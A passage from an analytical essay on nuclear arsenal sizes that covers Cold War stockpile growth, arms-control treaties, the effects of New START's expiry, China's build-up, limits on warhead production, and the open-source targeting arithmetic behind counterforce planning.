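Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, tested that conclusion against Soviet documents from the 1970s. He found that American intelligence had overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the strength of Soviet silos, that the Soviet force could not have carried out a successful first strike, and that its planners had concentrated on retaliation. For long-range missiles, this is strong evidence against the most alarming version of the superiority explanation, but it is much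 weaker evidence about the thousands of tactical warheads. The stockpile grew steadily whatever the United States was doing, which seems to fit better with Gray's account of design bureaus and factories working through one five-year plan after another.

Fear that American missile silos were vulnerable helped win support for the MX missile and the wider build-up of the early 1980s. But the American stockpile grew only from 22,886 warheads in 1982 to 23,575 in 1987, because the new weapons mostly replaced old ones.

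### MIRVs, and what the treaties capped

The United States began fitting MIRVs in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s. The 550 Minuteman III missiles carried three warheads each in place of one, which added 1,100 warheads without new silos. The United States kept fitting MIRVs after the ABM Treaty of 1972 largely ruled out Soviet missile defence, which had been one of their main justifications. This episode best supports McNamara's idea of momentum. The Soviet response comes close to the strict version of action and reaction, in which one side answers a weapon with the same weapon.

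The American stockpile rose from 25,830 warheads in 1971 to 28,537 in 1974, then fell as the services retired old bombs and tactical weapons. Meanwhile, MIRVs kept increasing the number of warheads for long-range missiles, which had reached 7,842 by 1984, according to NRDC. The stockpile was then smaller than in 1967, but far more of it could reach the Soviet Union within about half an hour.

The first arms-control agreements did not prevent this because they limited launchers rather than warheads. Satellite images could be used to count silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside each missile. Later treaties could limit warheads too because they added inspections.

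| Agreement | What it capped | What it left free |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | Silos and submarine launch tubes, at roughly the numbers built or under construction | Warheads per missile, bombers, tactical and stored warheads |
| SALT II (1979, never ratified) | 2,400 long-range launchers, later 2,250; at most 1,320 with MIRVs or long-range cruise missiles | The total number of warheads; tactical and stored warheads |
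| INF Treaty (1987) | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Missiles on aircraft and ships; the nuclear material in the warheads |
| START I (signed 1991, in force 1994) | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 launchers | Tactical and stored warheads; many bomber weapons, which the rules undercounted |
| SORT (2002) | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012 | Tactical and stored warheads; launchers |
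| New START (in force 2011) | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed launchers | Tactical and stored warheads; bomber weapons beyond one per aircraft |

SALT I froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit warheads. Between 1972 and 1980, the estimated Soviet stockpile grew from about 14,500 warheads to about 30,000. The INF Treaty went further by eliminating an entire class of missile, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them.

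SORT was the loosest of the later agreements. It had no verification measures and was due to expire on the day its limits took effect (Toon, Robock and Turco 2008, *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*). Arms-control agreements have traditionally not required either side to destroy warheads (Kristensen and Norris 2013, *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*). In the formula for explosions, the treaties mainly limited the share of the stockpile that was deployed and had much less effect on the stockpile's size.

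### The fall after 1986

The American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads in 1990 to 11,511 in 1993. START I could not have required that fall because it did not come into force until December 1994, although both governments were already preparing for it. The largest single step came in 1991, when President George H. W. Bush unilaterally ordered the Navy's tactical weapons ashore and brought home all but a few hundred of the nuclear weapons in NATO Europe. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts within days. According to NRDC, American non-strategic warheads fell from 7,816 in 1990 to 2,211 in 1994, a drop of more than 70 per cent, while strategic warheads fell by about a third.

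The exchange resembles Warnke's 1970s proposal that one side go first and the other follow, but it is weak evidence that the proposal would have worked then. By late 1991 the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, the Soviet economy was failing, and both governments feared that Moscow would lose control of weapons scattered across a disintegrating country. In terms of Richardson's model, grievance had collapsed, and both stockpiles were heading for a lower level.

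Gorbachev also attributed the cuts partly to models of nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Toon and colleagues quote him saying in 2000 that the models had been "a great stimulus to us". He said this long afterwards, and he also had economic reasons to cut, so it is hard to tell how much the models mattered.

A second big cut came under President George W. Bush. The stockpile fell from 10,027 in 2003 to 5,113 in 2009, and by more than 2,100 in 2007 alone. SORT did not require this cut, since it would have let him store the surplus warheads instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* attributes the vast majority of the American reduction to these two phases. From 2011, when New START took effect, to 2023, the stockpile fell by only 1,149 more.

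Both Bush cuts removed warheads that the armed forces no longer had much use for. Thousands of warheads had been kept for reasons unrelated to what the other side had, and governments could remove them quickly once they reconsidered the need for them.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and each treats the other as a likely enemy in a nuclear war. Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles* lists 38 warheads for India in 2005, 110 in 2015 and 150 in 2020, and 44, 125 and 160 for Pakistan. The 2026 estimates are 190 for India and 170 for Pakistan. Each country has added about six or seven warheads a year since 2005. In 1960, American factories built roughly three times that many every day.

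In 2013, Kristensen and Norris described India and Pakistan as in an arms race to deploy new types of weapon, and thought both stockpiles could overtake Britain's by the mid-2020s. Neither has, partly because Britain abandoned a plan to cut its stockpile to about 180 warheads, a level India would have passed.

Pakistan's motives partly resemble NATO's in the 1950s. It has a weaker army than India and has developed short-range nuclear missiles to deter an Indian invasion. India also has to consider China, whose stockpile has grown by about 270 warheads since 2020. Over the same period India added about 40 warheads and Pakistan about 10, which is hard to explain if India is responding only to Pakistan. But the estimates are rough enough that part of this gap could be error.

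### Three states that stayed small

Kristensen and Norris estimate that Britain's stockpile peaked at about 500 warheads in the 1970s and France's at about 540 in 1992. China's stockpile barely grew for decades. According to Atomic Archive, China had 222 warheads in 1985, 235 in 2005 and 260 in 2015. Over the same period, the combined American and Soviet stockpiles rose to their peak and then fell by more than four-fifths. Older estimates put China's stockpile above 400 warheads in the 1980s and 1990s, but Norris and Kristensen halved their estimate in 2006 based on new information.

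Poverty may explain why China did not race in the 1960s and 1970s, but its economy grew about tenfold between 1990 and 2015 while its stockpile grew by a few dozen warheads. Britain and France are weaker evidence because they could rely on the American arsenal for protection, and they might have built many more warheads if they had been alone. China had no such protector. In 1969 its troops fought Soviet troops on their shared border, when the Soviet Union had about 10,500 warheads and China had about 50.

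Britain wanted to be able to destroy Moscow on its own, France wanted to threaten more damage than conquering France would be worth, and China wanted to be able to retaliate. As Jervis's argument implies, a state with those aims need not have as many warheads as its enemy. But a state that wants to destroy its enemy's weapons needs more warheads every time the enemy builds another silo. The superpowers also wanted to be able to destroy each other's weapons, and they built thousands of battlefield weapons as well.

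Racing was a choice in the sense that China faced both superpowers for years and kept a stockpile about one per cent the size of either's. But China's restraint depended on its leaders believing that enough of a small force would survive an attack. China had about 350 warheads in 2020 and has about 620 now.

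## How a new arms race could add warheads

A government that wants more warheads ready for use can take them out of storage or make new ones. Moving stored warheads onto existing missiles or bombers that have room for them is called an "upload". It raises d, the share of the stockpile that is deployed, without changing W, the stockpile in the formula for explosions. An upload can take from a few days to several years, depending on the launcher. Building new launchers and warheads generally takes longer, but there is no fixed limit on how many can be added.

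### Uploading, from fastest to slowest

Bombers are the quickest to arm. The United States took its bombers off alert in 1992 and put their weapons in storage, but crews could load those stored at bomber bases within days or weeks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, an analysis of the end of New START. The report estimates that up to 800 weapons are available for bombers, of which about 300 are already at the bases and count as deployed. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, calculates that bombers could gain about 480 weapons, which trucks would bring from an underground depot in New Mexico. New START's counting rule for bombers would have allowed this increase.

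Adding warheads to submarines would take months, since each has to return to port in turn. An American submarine missile carries four or five warheads on average and has room for eight. The Federation estimates that filling every missile would add 800 to 900 warheads. Knox estimates 950 and puts the time for the whole fleet at about six months. But a crew cannot fire part of a missile, so if every missile carried eight warheads, a submarine could not launch fewer than eight, and war planners want smaller options. The Federation therefore thinks an increase of 400 to 500 is more realistic.

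Adding warheads to land-based missiles would take the longest. Each of the 400 American missiles carries one warhead, and about half could carry three, so the Air Force could add at most about 400 warheads. Knox expects this to take several years because there is a shortage of workers and facilities. Some missiles would also need a new "bus", the final stage that releases the warheads one by one, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*.

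Russia has the same three options on a similar timetable. The Federation thinks Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, 200 to 300 to its submarines, and hundreds to its bombers. The table gives Knox's maximum for each type of launcher.

| Launchers | Deployed now | Maximum after upload | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bombers | 300 | 780 | Days to weeks |
| American submarines | 970 | 1,920 | About six months |
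| American land-based missiles | 400 | 800 | Several years |
| **American total** | **1,670** | **3,500** | |
| Russian bombers | 200 | 586 | Hours to days |
| Russian submarines | 704 | 992 | Months |
| Russian land-based missiles | 892 | 1,254 | Several years |
| **Russian total** | **1,796** | **2,832** | |

The Federation concludes that both arsenals could nearly double, which is about right for the United States. Its deployed strategic force would slightly more than double if fully loaded, or grow by about 80 per cent, to 3,000 warheads, using the more realistic figure for submarines.

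The claim is too strong for Russia. Kristensen and colleagues now count only about 810 strategic warheads in Russian storage. Deploying all of them would increase Russia's deployed force by 45 per cent, from 1,796 to about 2,600. They also give a figure of up to 60 per cent, but it comes from a 2023 calculation. Together, the United States and Russia could increase their deployed strategic warheads by three-quarters, from about 3,470 to about 6,100.

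### Why a full upload is unlikely

The 1,830 warheads that the United States could add are its entire strategic reserve. The reserve exists partly so that the military can replace a type of warhead that turns out to be faulty, and adding them all would leave no replacements. The maximum is also falling. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government plans to retire several hundred of the stored warheads before 2030.

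Putting three warheads on a silo missile makes it a more attractive target. If an attacker uses two warheads on each silo, destroying 200 missiles takes 400 warheads. That attack eliminates 200 warheads if each missile carries one, and 600 if each carries three. This is why the United States removed the extra warheads, and putting them back would increase the pressure on a president to launch the missiles before an incoming attack arrived.

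There are also practical obstacles to adding warheads. The technicians who would install them are already behind schedule on replacing the missiles, and live weapons on parked bombers would be more exposed to accidents and terrorists. Russia's submarine planners also want smaller options. The Federation of American Scientists thinks that if either side adds warheads, it will probably do so quickly on a few systems and gradually on others over several years.

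An upload matters most in the first hours of a war, because crews might load many of the stored warheads later anyway.

### What Washington and Moscow have done since New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The previous September, Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, without inspections, if the United States did the same, and Donald Trump had said it sounded like a good idea. Two days after the treaty expired, the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal in which neither side would do anything drastic for six months. If the deal existed, it would have run out in August. State Department official Christopher Yeaw has since called New START a "bad deal" and said the United States rejected the Russian offer.

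Russia says it is keeping to the old treaty's limits for now and will reconsider in 2027. Outsiders have no good way to check this, since the two sides no longer exchange data. Even in 2024, before the treaty ended, the State Department thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of the year.

The United States has prepared to upload, but it is not clear that it has decided to. After the treaty expired, the Air Force told TWZ that it could put multiple warheads on its Minuteman III missiles and make its whole B-52 fleet nuclear-capable if the president ordered it. The government had not then announced a plan to do either. Thirty of the 76 B-52s can carry only conventional weapons. Converting them would not by itself add warheads, because the other 46 can already carry 920 cruise missiles and the United States has about 500.

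To comply with New START, the Navy disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its 14 submarines. In July 2025 Congress set aside $62 million to reopen them, with work to begin after 1 March 2026. The 56 extra tubes would let the Navy spread the same number of warheads over more missiles. If it loaded all 1,920 warheads, each missile would carry fewer than six on average instead of about seven. Reopening the tubes therefore weakens one of the main arguments against a large upload.

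Other signs point towards restraint with long-range weapons. In August, Pentagon officials previewed a new nuclear strategy that puts more weight on tactical weapons and limited strikes. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) cites an NBC News report that the strategy will also put less weight on "damage limitation", the aim of destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can hit the United States. Dropping that aim would remove much of the case for a larger strategic force, which alarmed supporters of such a force in Congress. The Association, which campaigns for arms control, thinks the shift could avert a strategic arms race but worries that it makes the United States more reliant on threats to use nuclear weapons first.

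### China's build-up

China is adding warheads and launchers at the same time. According to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026), a study based on Chinese-language sources, it had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. China now has about 620. Since 2020 it has built some 320 silos for intercontinental missiles in three desert fields, and it is more than doubling its silos for the older DF-5. Kristensen and Korda estimate that by January 2026 it had more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States.

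In its 2025 report on China's military, the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The report put the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and described production as slower than before (Korda, 2026, *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*). To reach 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would have to add about 76 warheads a year. It has averaged about 45 a year since 2020 and added about 20 in 2025.

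The silos are stronger evidence for the projection than those rates are. The Pentagon thinks China has put missiles in more than 100 of them, though Korda's team has not been able to confirm this from satellite images. Kristensen and colleagues already assign up to 160 of China's 620 warheads to the new silos. One warhead for each of the other 160 silos would bring the total to about 780. To pass 1,000, China would also have to put several warheads on some of its missiles or build more warheads for submarines and mobile launchers.

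Past projections of China's arsenal have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but it had fewer than 300. More recent projections have been too low. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues that the Pentagon habitually underestimates China, and quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made". But the Pentagon has not repeated its 2022 projection of about 1,500 warheads by 2035.

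### Why China is building

The Chinese government says its policy has not changed. In a November 2025 white paper, it repeated that it will never use nuclear weapons first, keeps its forces at "the minimum level required for national security", and will never take part in an arms race. It has never said how many warheads the minimum is, so the policy puts almost no limit on the size of its arsenal.

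Zhang thinks China is expanding its nuclear force so that it can retaliate against the United States, as it once could against the Soviet Union. On his account, China built its 1980s force to retaliate against Soviet cities, and its leaders stopped expanding it once they thought it could. That force could do almost nothing to the United States, which was then close to being an ally. After 2011 Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary, and they settled the scale of the new force during the military reforms of 2015–16. They could no longer rely on the old force to strike back, because American missiles were accurate enough to destroy Chinese launchers and American interceptors might stop any missiles that survived.

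This helps explain why China kept its nuclear force small for so long and then expanded it so much. It also makes China's earlier restraint less reassuring, because that restraint depended on which enemy China had in mind. In Zhang's view, the eventual size of China's force will depend heavily on what the United States builds, including Golden Dome, its planned missile shield.

Some American officials think that China wants parity with the United States. Kristensen and colleagues reply that even 1,500 warheads would be less than half of the current American stockpile. Defence officials respond that the warheads a country has fielded matter more than its stockpile. This argument has some merit, since 1,500 warheads on launchers would be close to the 1,670 strategic warheads the United States has deployed. But the comparison would hold only if China also stopped keeping nearly all of its warheads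 in storage.

A third view is that China wants to be able to fight a limited nuclear war, perhaps over Taiwan. The best evidence for it is the Pentagon's judgement that China is probably seeking warheads of less than 10 kilotons for its accurate regional missiles. A country that only wants to be able to destroy some of an attacker's cities has little use for such weapons. In a 2024 study of the political causes of the build-up, the Carnegie Endowment also doubts that China still seeks only a stable nuclear relationship with the United States.

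More than one of these explanations could be true. Zhang's fits the timing and the silos better than the parity view does, and it doesn't assume that Chinese leaders abandoned what they had said for decades. It explains low-yield regional weapons less well. If China passes 1,000 warheads while American defences and strategic forces stay about the same, fear of losing the ability to retaliate would be a much weaker explanation.

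China has long refused to negotiate limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. On 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They also repeated the 1985 formula that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), the joint statement included no steps towards limiting arsenals. Xi did not repeat the demand for deep cuts first, and it is unclear whether he has dropped it. That morning, Trump had told Fox News that the Chinese would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 warheads, which he said was hard for him to do. That cut would leave the United States with about 1,700.

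### Britain and France

Britain and France also plan to enlarge their arsenals, by much smaller amounts. Britain's higher ceiling allows at most 35 more warheads, and outsiders may not know when it reaches the ceiling because the government no longer publishes its numbers. Britain is also buying 12 American F-35A aircraft that can carry nuclear bombs. In the early 2030s they will join NATO's arrangement for sharing American weapons, so they will add no British warheads.

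Kristensen and colleagues include France among the states that have decided to increase their arsenals. Only 10 of its 290 warheads are in storage, so to deploy many more, France would have to make new ones or bring back some of the 80 it has retired. If France returned to its 1992 peak of about 540, the world's stockpile would rise by less than 3 per cent.

### Limits on making more

Once a country has loaded its reserve, it needs new warheads, new launchers or both to expand further. The United States has 1,930 warheads in reserve but is slow to build launchers. Its new land-based missile, Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original cost, so the present missiles will have to serve until 2050 or later. China, by contrast, built hundreds of silos in a few years but is short of warheads to put in them.

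The obstacle to new US warheads is making "pits", the plutonium cores of the fission bombs that set off thermonuclear warheads. In 2015 Congress ordered the government to be able to make 80 a year by 2030. Knox reports that officials now accept they will miss that date, and the project still has no complete schedule or official cost estimate. Even if the United States made 80 pits a year and used every one in an additional warhead, its stockpile would take more than 340 years to return to its 1967 peak.

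Returning retired warheads to service would be a faster way to enlarge the stockpile. About 1,342 American and 1,020 Russian retired warheads are still largely intact, and the United States dismantled only 69 in 2023. Neither country could bring all of them back, because some would need new parts and others have been stripped for components or are being kept to supply them for newer warheads.

Money also limits expansion, though less strictly. The Congressional Budget Office expects American nuclear forces to cost $946 billion between 2025 and 2034. That covers replacing and operating an arsenal that Kristensen and colleagues expect to shrink slightly. A larger arsenal would cost more, and the programme is already short of skilled workers.

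Russia may be better placed to add warheads. In 2019 an American intelligence chief said that Russia could process thousands of warheads a year. That figure includes taking apart and refurbishing old ones, so it may be able to make fewer new ones. The war in Ukraine has also taken up factories and money. Sarmat, Russia's new heavy missile, is more than eight years late and had a long run of failures before a successful test in May 2026.

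China's supply of plutonium limits how many warheads it can build. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that it has about 2.9 tonnes for weapons, along with 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, and think this might be enough for about 1,000 warheads. Going far beyond that would require more plutonium. China is building two breeder reactors, which make plutonium as they run, and by some estimates they could yield 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. That would be enough for roughly 110 warheads a year at about 3 kilograms each, the average if 2.9 tonnes were spread over 1,000 warheads.

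That figure is close to a maximum, because other countries have had serious trouble running breeder reactors, China says its own are for civilian power, and one was still under construction when the Pentagon last reported. Zhang, though, thinks fissile material constrains China less than people often assume. Either way, the limits on all three countries probably rule out a return to Cold War numbers in the next ten years. They are much less reassuring over thirty years, which is enough time for a government to build reactors and factories.

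### How large a three-way race could get

Founders Pledge, which advises donors, has sketched a scenario in which the limits no longer hold. In it, China builds after 2035 as the Soviet Union did between 1960 and 1982, when the Soviet stockpile grew from about 1,600 warheads to about 34,000. The United States and Russia match China weapon for weapon. The world would then have about 100,000 warheads by 2057, compared with about 70,000 at the Cold War peak.

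Founders Pledge offers this as something we can imagine, and it should not be read as a forecast. China would have to add nearly 1,500 warheads a year on average, more than thirteen times what the two breeder reactors could supply. Much of the Soviet growth was in tactical weapons for a land war in Europe, and China has no obvious need for tens of thousands of those. The most doubtful assumption is that the other two countries would fully match China's build-up. That would be a very strong reaction in Richardson's model, and the American stockpile shrank during most of the Soviet build-up.

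Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, made a more extreme estimate in an online forum post, *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"* (2020). He argued that present arsenals are a poor guide to the worst war that might happen, because modern economies could afford far more weapons than exist. If the United States and China each spent as large a share of GDP on their armed forces as the United States did in the 1950s, and put half of that money into nuclear weapons, he thought they could reach millions of warheads in a decade or so.

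He starts with American military spending of about $700 billion, or one-thirtieth of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $21 trillion. A tenth of GDP is $2.1 trillion, and half of that, $1.05 trillion a year, would go to nuclear weapons. He puts the full cost of an intercontinental missile at $50 million to $100 million, so the money would buy between 10,500 and 21,000 missiles a year. His figure of more than 20,000 is therefore correct as a yearly rate if each missile costs $50 million.

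Shulman's own prices do not support his step from missiles to millions of warheads. He puts the cost of a warhead at about $20 million. If the price of a missile includes one warhead, a missile with five costs $130 million to $180 million, and $1.05 trillion a year buys 29,000 to 40,000 warheads a year, with missiles to carry them. Two countries doing this for ten years would have roughly 600,000 to 800,000 warheads, or just over a million if they bought only warheads and no missiles. To reach two million, the cost per warhead, including its share of the missile, would have to fall from between $26 million and $36 million to about $10 million. Shulman expects mass production to cut costs, so this is possible, but his claim depends on costs falling that far.

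At first, production would limit a buildup much more than money would. Even 29,000 warheads a year is four times what American factories made in 1960 and more than 350 times the goal of 80 pits a year. At 3 kilograms each, the warheads would need about 87 tonnes of plutonium a year, about 260 times what China's two breeder reactors could produce. A country would need years to build reactors and factories before it could spend most of the money on weapons. But the American surge of the 1950s took only about a decade, so a rich country that was frightened enough could probably overcome this limit in a decade or two.

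Shulman adds that if artificial intelligence and robots greatly sped up economic growth, the number of warheads could be orders of magnitude higher. An economy ten times as large could buy ten times as many weapons with the same share of its income, and robots that quickly built reactors and factories would also ease the limit on production. Growth alone would not give countries a reason to want more weapons. China, for example, kept its arsenal small during its boom years.

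## Targets and the number of warheads assigned to them

When China builds a missile silo, American planners gain a target. The number of warheads a state wants depends on how many its rival has if it targets the rival's forces (counterforce), but not if it targets cities and industry (countervalue), because building missiles doesn't give a country more cities. A state's choice of targets therefore strongly influences whether it reacts to a rival's build-up. It also determines where the warheads would explode, and so how many people each would kill.

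Keir Lieber and Daryl Press point out in the Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023) that a state might hit military sites to punish or frighten an enemy rather than disarm it. Only a disarming strike has to destroy nearly all of the enemy's weapons, which is why it takes so many warheads.

### From a list of targets to a number of warheads

*The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues, 2001) reconstructs the American planning process from open sources. The president signs general guidance, and the defense secretary turns it into a policy for using the weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff then write a document of about 250 pages that includes the damage required for each kind of target. Strategic Command picks targets from an intelligence list of at least 150,000 military sites, groups neighbouring targets into aimpoints that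 one explosion can cover, and assigns warheads to each aimpoint. Planners test the resulting plan in a simulated war against an imagined Russian plan.

The central quantity is damage expectancy, the probability that the warheads sent to a target will destroy it. A textbook formula gives the chance that one working warhead does so:

$$P_k = 1 - 0.5^{(R/m)^2}$$

Here $R$ is the lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion destroys that kind of target, and $m$ is the median miss distance, so half of all warheads land within $m$ of the target. A warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the target if $R$ equals $m$, and about a 94 per cent chance if $R$ is twice $m$.

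Alan Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, derives the formula from two assumptions. Misses scatter around the target in a normal distribution, and the explosion destroys every target inside the lethal radius and none outside it. Because the lethal radius grows with the cube root of yield, doubling the yield multiplies the exponent by about 1.6, while halving the miss distance multiplies it by four. McKinzie's team calculated what this means for American warheads aimed at the silos of Russia's SS-18 missile:

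| Warhead | Yield (kilotons) | Median miss (metres) | Chance with one warhead | Chance with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W76 | 100 | 229 | 10% | 20% |
| W76 | 100 | 129 | 29% | 49% |
| W88 | 475 | 183 | 44% | 69% |
| W88 | 475 | 129 | 69% | 90% |
| W87 | 300 | 91 | 81% | 96% |

The W87 is more likely to destroy this silo than the more powerful W88 because it lands closer to the target. The textbook formula would put its chance at about 86 per cent. The lower figure probably reflects a more realistic model in which damage falls off gradually with distance instead of stopping at a fixed radius.

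These figures leave out reliability, the chance that the missile and warhead work at all. If reliability is $r$ and $n$ warheads succeed or fail independently, damage expectancy is

$$DE = 1 - (1 - rP_k)^n$$

Suppose an attacker wants to destroy 400 silos with warheads that have a kill probability of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.8. One warhead then has a 72 per cent chance of destroying its silo.

| Warheads per silo | Warheads used | Damage expectancy | Silos left |
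|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 72% | 112 |
| 2 | 800 | 92% | 31 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 98% | 9 |

The first 400 warheads destroy 288 silos, the next 400 destroy 81, and a third 400 destroy fewer than 25. The number of warheads a planner asks for therefore depends heavily on the level of damage set in the guidance. 800 warheads are enough to destroy 90 per cent of the silos, but destroying 95 per cent takes about 1,000, because about half the silos then need a third warhead.

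Two warheads on the same missile do not fail independently. If all the failures in the example were missile failures, and both warheads for each silo were on the same missile, about 83 silos would survive instead of 31. Planners can reduce this problem by targeting each silo with warheads from two different missiles.

McKinzie's team assigned two warheads to each of the 360 silos that Russia then had, and expected 24 silos to escape severe damage. Those 720 warheads were more than half of the 1,289 in the largest version of the attack they modelled on Russian nuclear forces. The rest were aimed at submarine and bomber bases, mobile missile garrisons, storage sites, weapons factories and communications. The team set all 720 to explode at ground level, although that makes the fallout worse, because the chance of destroying a silo falls quickly to zero above about 200 metres and the error in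 the height of the explosion could be that large.

### What a new silo costs the other side

On these figures, an attacker would need about two warheads for each new silo. Targeting China's three new silo fields alone would take about 640, nearly two-fifths of the strategic warheads the United States has deployed. Unless the attacker can tell empty silos from full ones, it would need as many warheads for each empty silo as for each full one.

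Stronger silos also raise the number of warheads assigned to each one. A 335-kiloton Minuteman warhead had a 66 per cent chance of destroying a Soviet SS-11 silo, but only 39 per cent against the harder SS-17 silo. Three warheads raised the chance against an SS-17 silo to 77 per cent.

An attacker that uses two warheads to destroy one loses more warheads than its enemy, but MIRVs reverse this. Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 warheads on silo-based missiles, with the kill probability and reliability used above. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires them all destroys about 720 missiles and has none left, while its enemy has about 280. If each side instead has 100 missiles with ten warheads each, the attacker can fire 20 missiles, aim two warheads at each enemy silo, and destroy about 92 missiles carrying 920 warheads. The attacker then has 800 warheads left and its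 enemy has about 80.

The stockpiles are the same size in both cases, but in the second each side has a strong reason to fire first, a difference that warhead counts alone would not show.

### Whether targets drove the numbers

According to McKinzie and colleagues, the list of targets for American nuclear weapons contained about 16,000 sites in 1985, 12,500 at the end of the Cold War and about 2,500 in 2001. Of those 2,500, about 2,000 were in Russia, 300 to 400 in China and the rest elsewhere. Officially, the enemy's forces determine the list, the list determines how many warheads the war plan needs, and the military asks for that many.

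There is some evidence that more demanding target lists led to requests for more weapons. When Robert McNamara made Soviet forces the main targets in the early 1960s, the armed services responded with proposals for new weapons and larger budgets. He then tried to limit these by setting a fixed goal, "assured destruction", for the share of Soviet population and industry that American forces had to be able to destroy. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration's guidance called for forces that could destroy Soviet leaders, armed forces and war industry over a prolonged war and still leave a reserve. The administration also requested more weapons.

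Warheads also seem to have come before targets. The United States approved its first single nuclear war plan in December 1960, when it already had more than 18,000 warheads. Until then the armed services had planned separately and often assigned weapons to the same places. In November 1960, President Dwight Eisenhower sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to Omaha to look at the plans. The number of targets and the amount of overkill horrified Eisenhower. The approved plan called for launching every American strategic weapon once nuclear war with the Soviet Union began, so a larger arsenal meant a larger attack.

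In the 1990s political leaders changed the requirement to fit a smaller force. When the Clinton administration considered a limit of 2,500 strategic warheads, military planners objected that they could not carry out the existing guidance with so few. The administration rewrote the guidance in 1997, dropping the aim of prevailing in a prolonged nuclear war but keeping most of the rest, and found that a smaller force would be enough. Russia had also dismantled many missiles by then, and American warheads had become more accurate.

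The Natural Resources Defense Council, which published this history, wants to abolish nuclear weapons, and McKinzie's team says the planning process itself generates warhead requirements. The dates fit a more modest claim, that target lists helped the services defend the numbers they had or wanted, and changed when a president insisted on fewer. A requirement of, say, 3,000 warheads therefore depends partly on the enemy and partly on the choice of what to aim at.

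### Whether large arsenals spare cities

Some defenders of counterforce argue that it is more humane than threatening cities. If it is, and if it takes a large arsenal, then more warheads could mean a less severe war. The argument has five steps:

1. To deter an enemy, a state must be able to destroy something the enemy values.
2. Cities are few and easy to destroy, so a small force can threaten them. Military targets are numerous and often hardened, so only a large force can destroy most of them.
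3. A state with few warheads must therefore threaten cities, while a state with many can threaten forces instead.
4. In a war, each state would attack the targets it had planned to attack.
5. Attacks on forces kill fewer people than attacks on cities, and they also destroy weapons that the enemy would otherwise have fired.

Supporters and opponents of targeting cities agree that the number of warheads a state needs depends on its targets. Keith Payne (2023), a former Pentagon official who opposes targeting cities, explains that planners following such a policy can determine the size of the force simply by choosing a set of cities and counting the weapons needed to destroy them. Lieber and Press suggest that a total of 1,000 warheads might guarantee that 100 survive to hit an enemy's cities. To retaliate with two warheads against each of 400 silos, a state would need 800 surviving warheads.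 That would require a total of 8,000 warheads if one in ten survived, as in Lieber and Press's example, and 1,600 even if half survived.

A model by McKinzie's team also supports the comparison of deaths. In the model, about 1,300 warheads used against Russian nuclear forces caused at most a third as many casualties as fewer than 200 warheads used against Russian cities.

Small forces do not have to aim at cities. Payne (2016) describes one proposal for 400 to 500 warheads aimed at Russia's power grid, transport and major industry. But many power stations and rail yards are in or near cities, so officially targeting infrastructure instead of cities would protect residents less than the wording suggests.

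#### Military targets near cities

The same is true of many military targets. James Acton's *Two Myths about Counterforce* (2023) lists some that an American plan would probably include. Russia's National Defense Control Center is in downtown Moscow, and the headquarters of China's missile force is in north-west Beijing. Russia has a bomber base and a mobile missile base within 200 kilometres of Moscow and a silo field within 250, so fallout could reach the city whichever way the wind blew. Another mobile missile base is within 30 kilometres of the centre of Novosibirsk, which has 1.6 million people. Leadership bunkers around Moscow and Beijing are buried, so an attacker might use several of its most powerful warheads on each one.

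Payne and three other former officials quoted a NATO commander, General Bernard Rogers, who said in 1986 that he would not fire a nuclear weapon into a city. Acton replies that Rogers was talking about the short-range weapons under his command, and that the cities he had in mind were almost certainly West German. American policy at the time allowed attacks on Soviet leaders and industry, many of them in cities.

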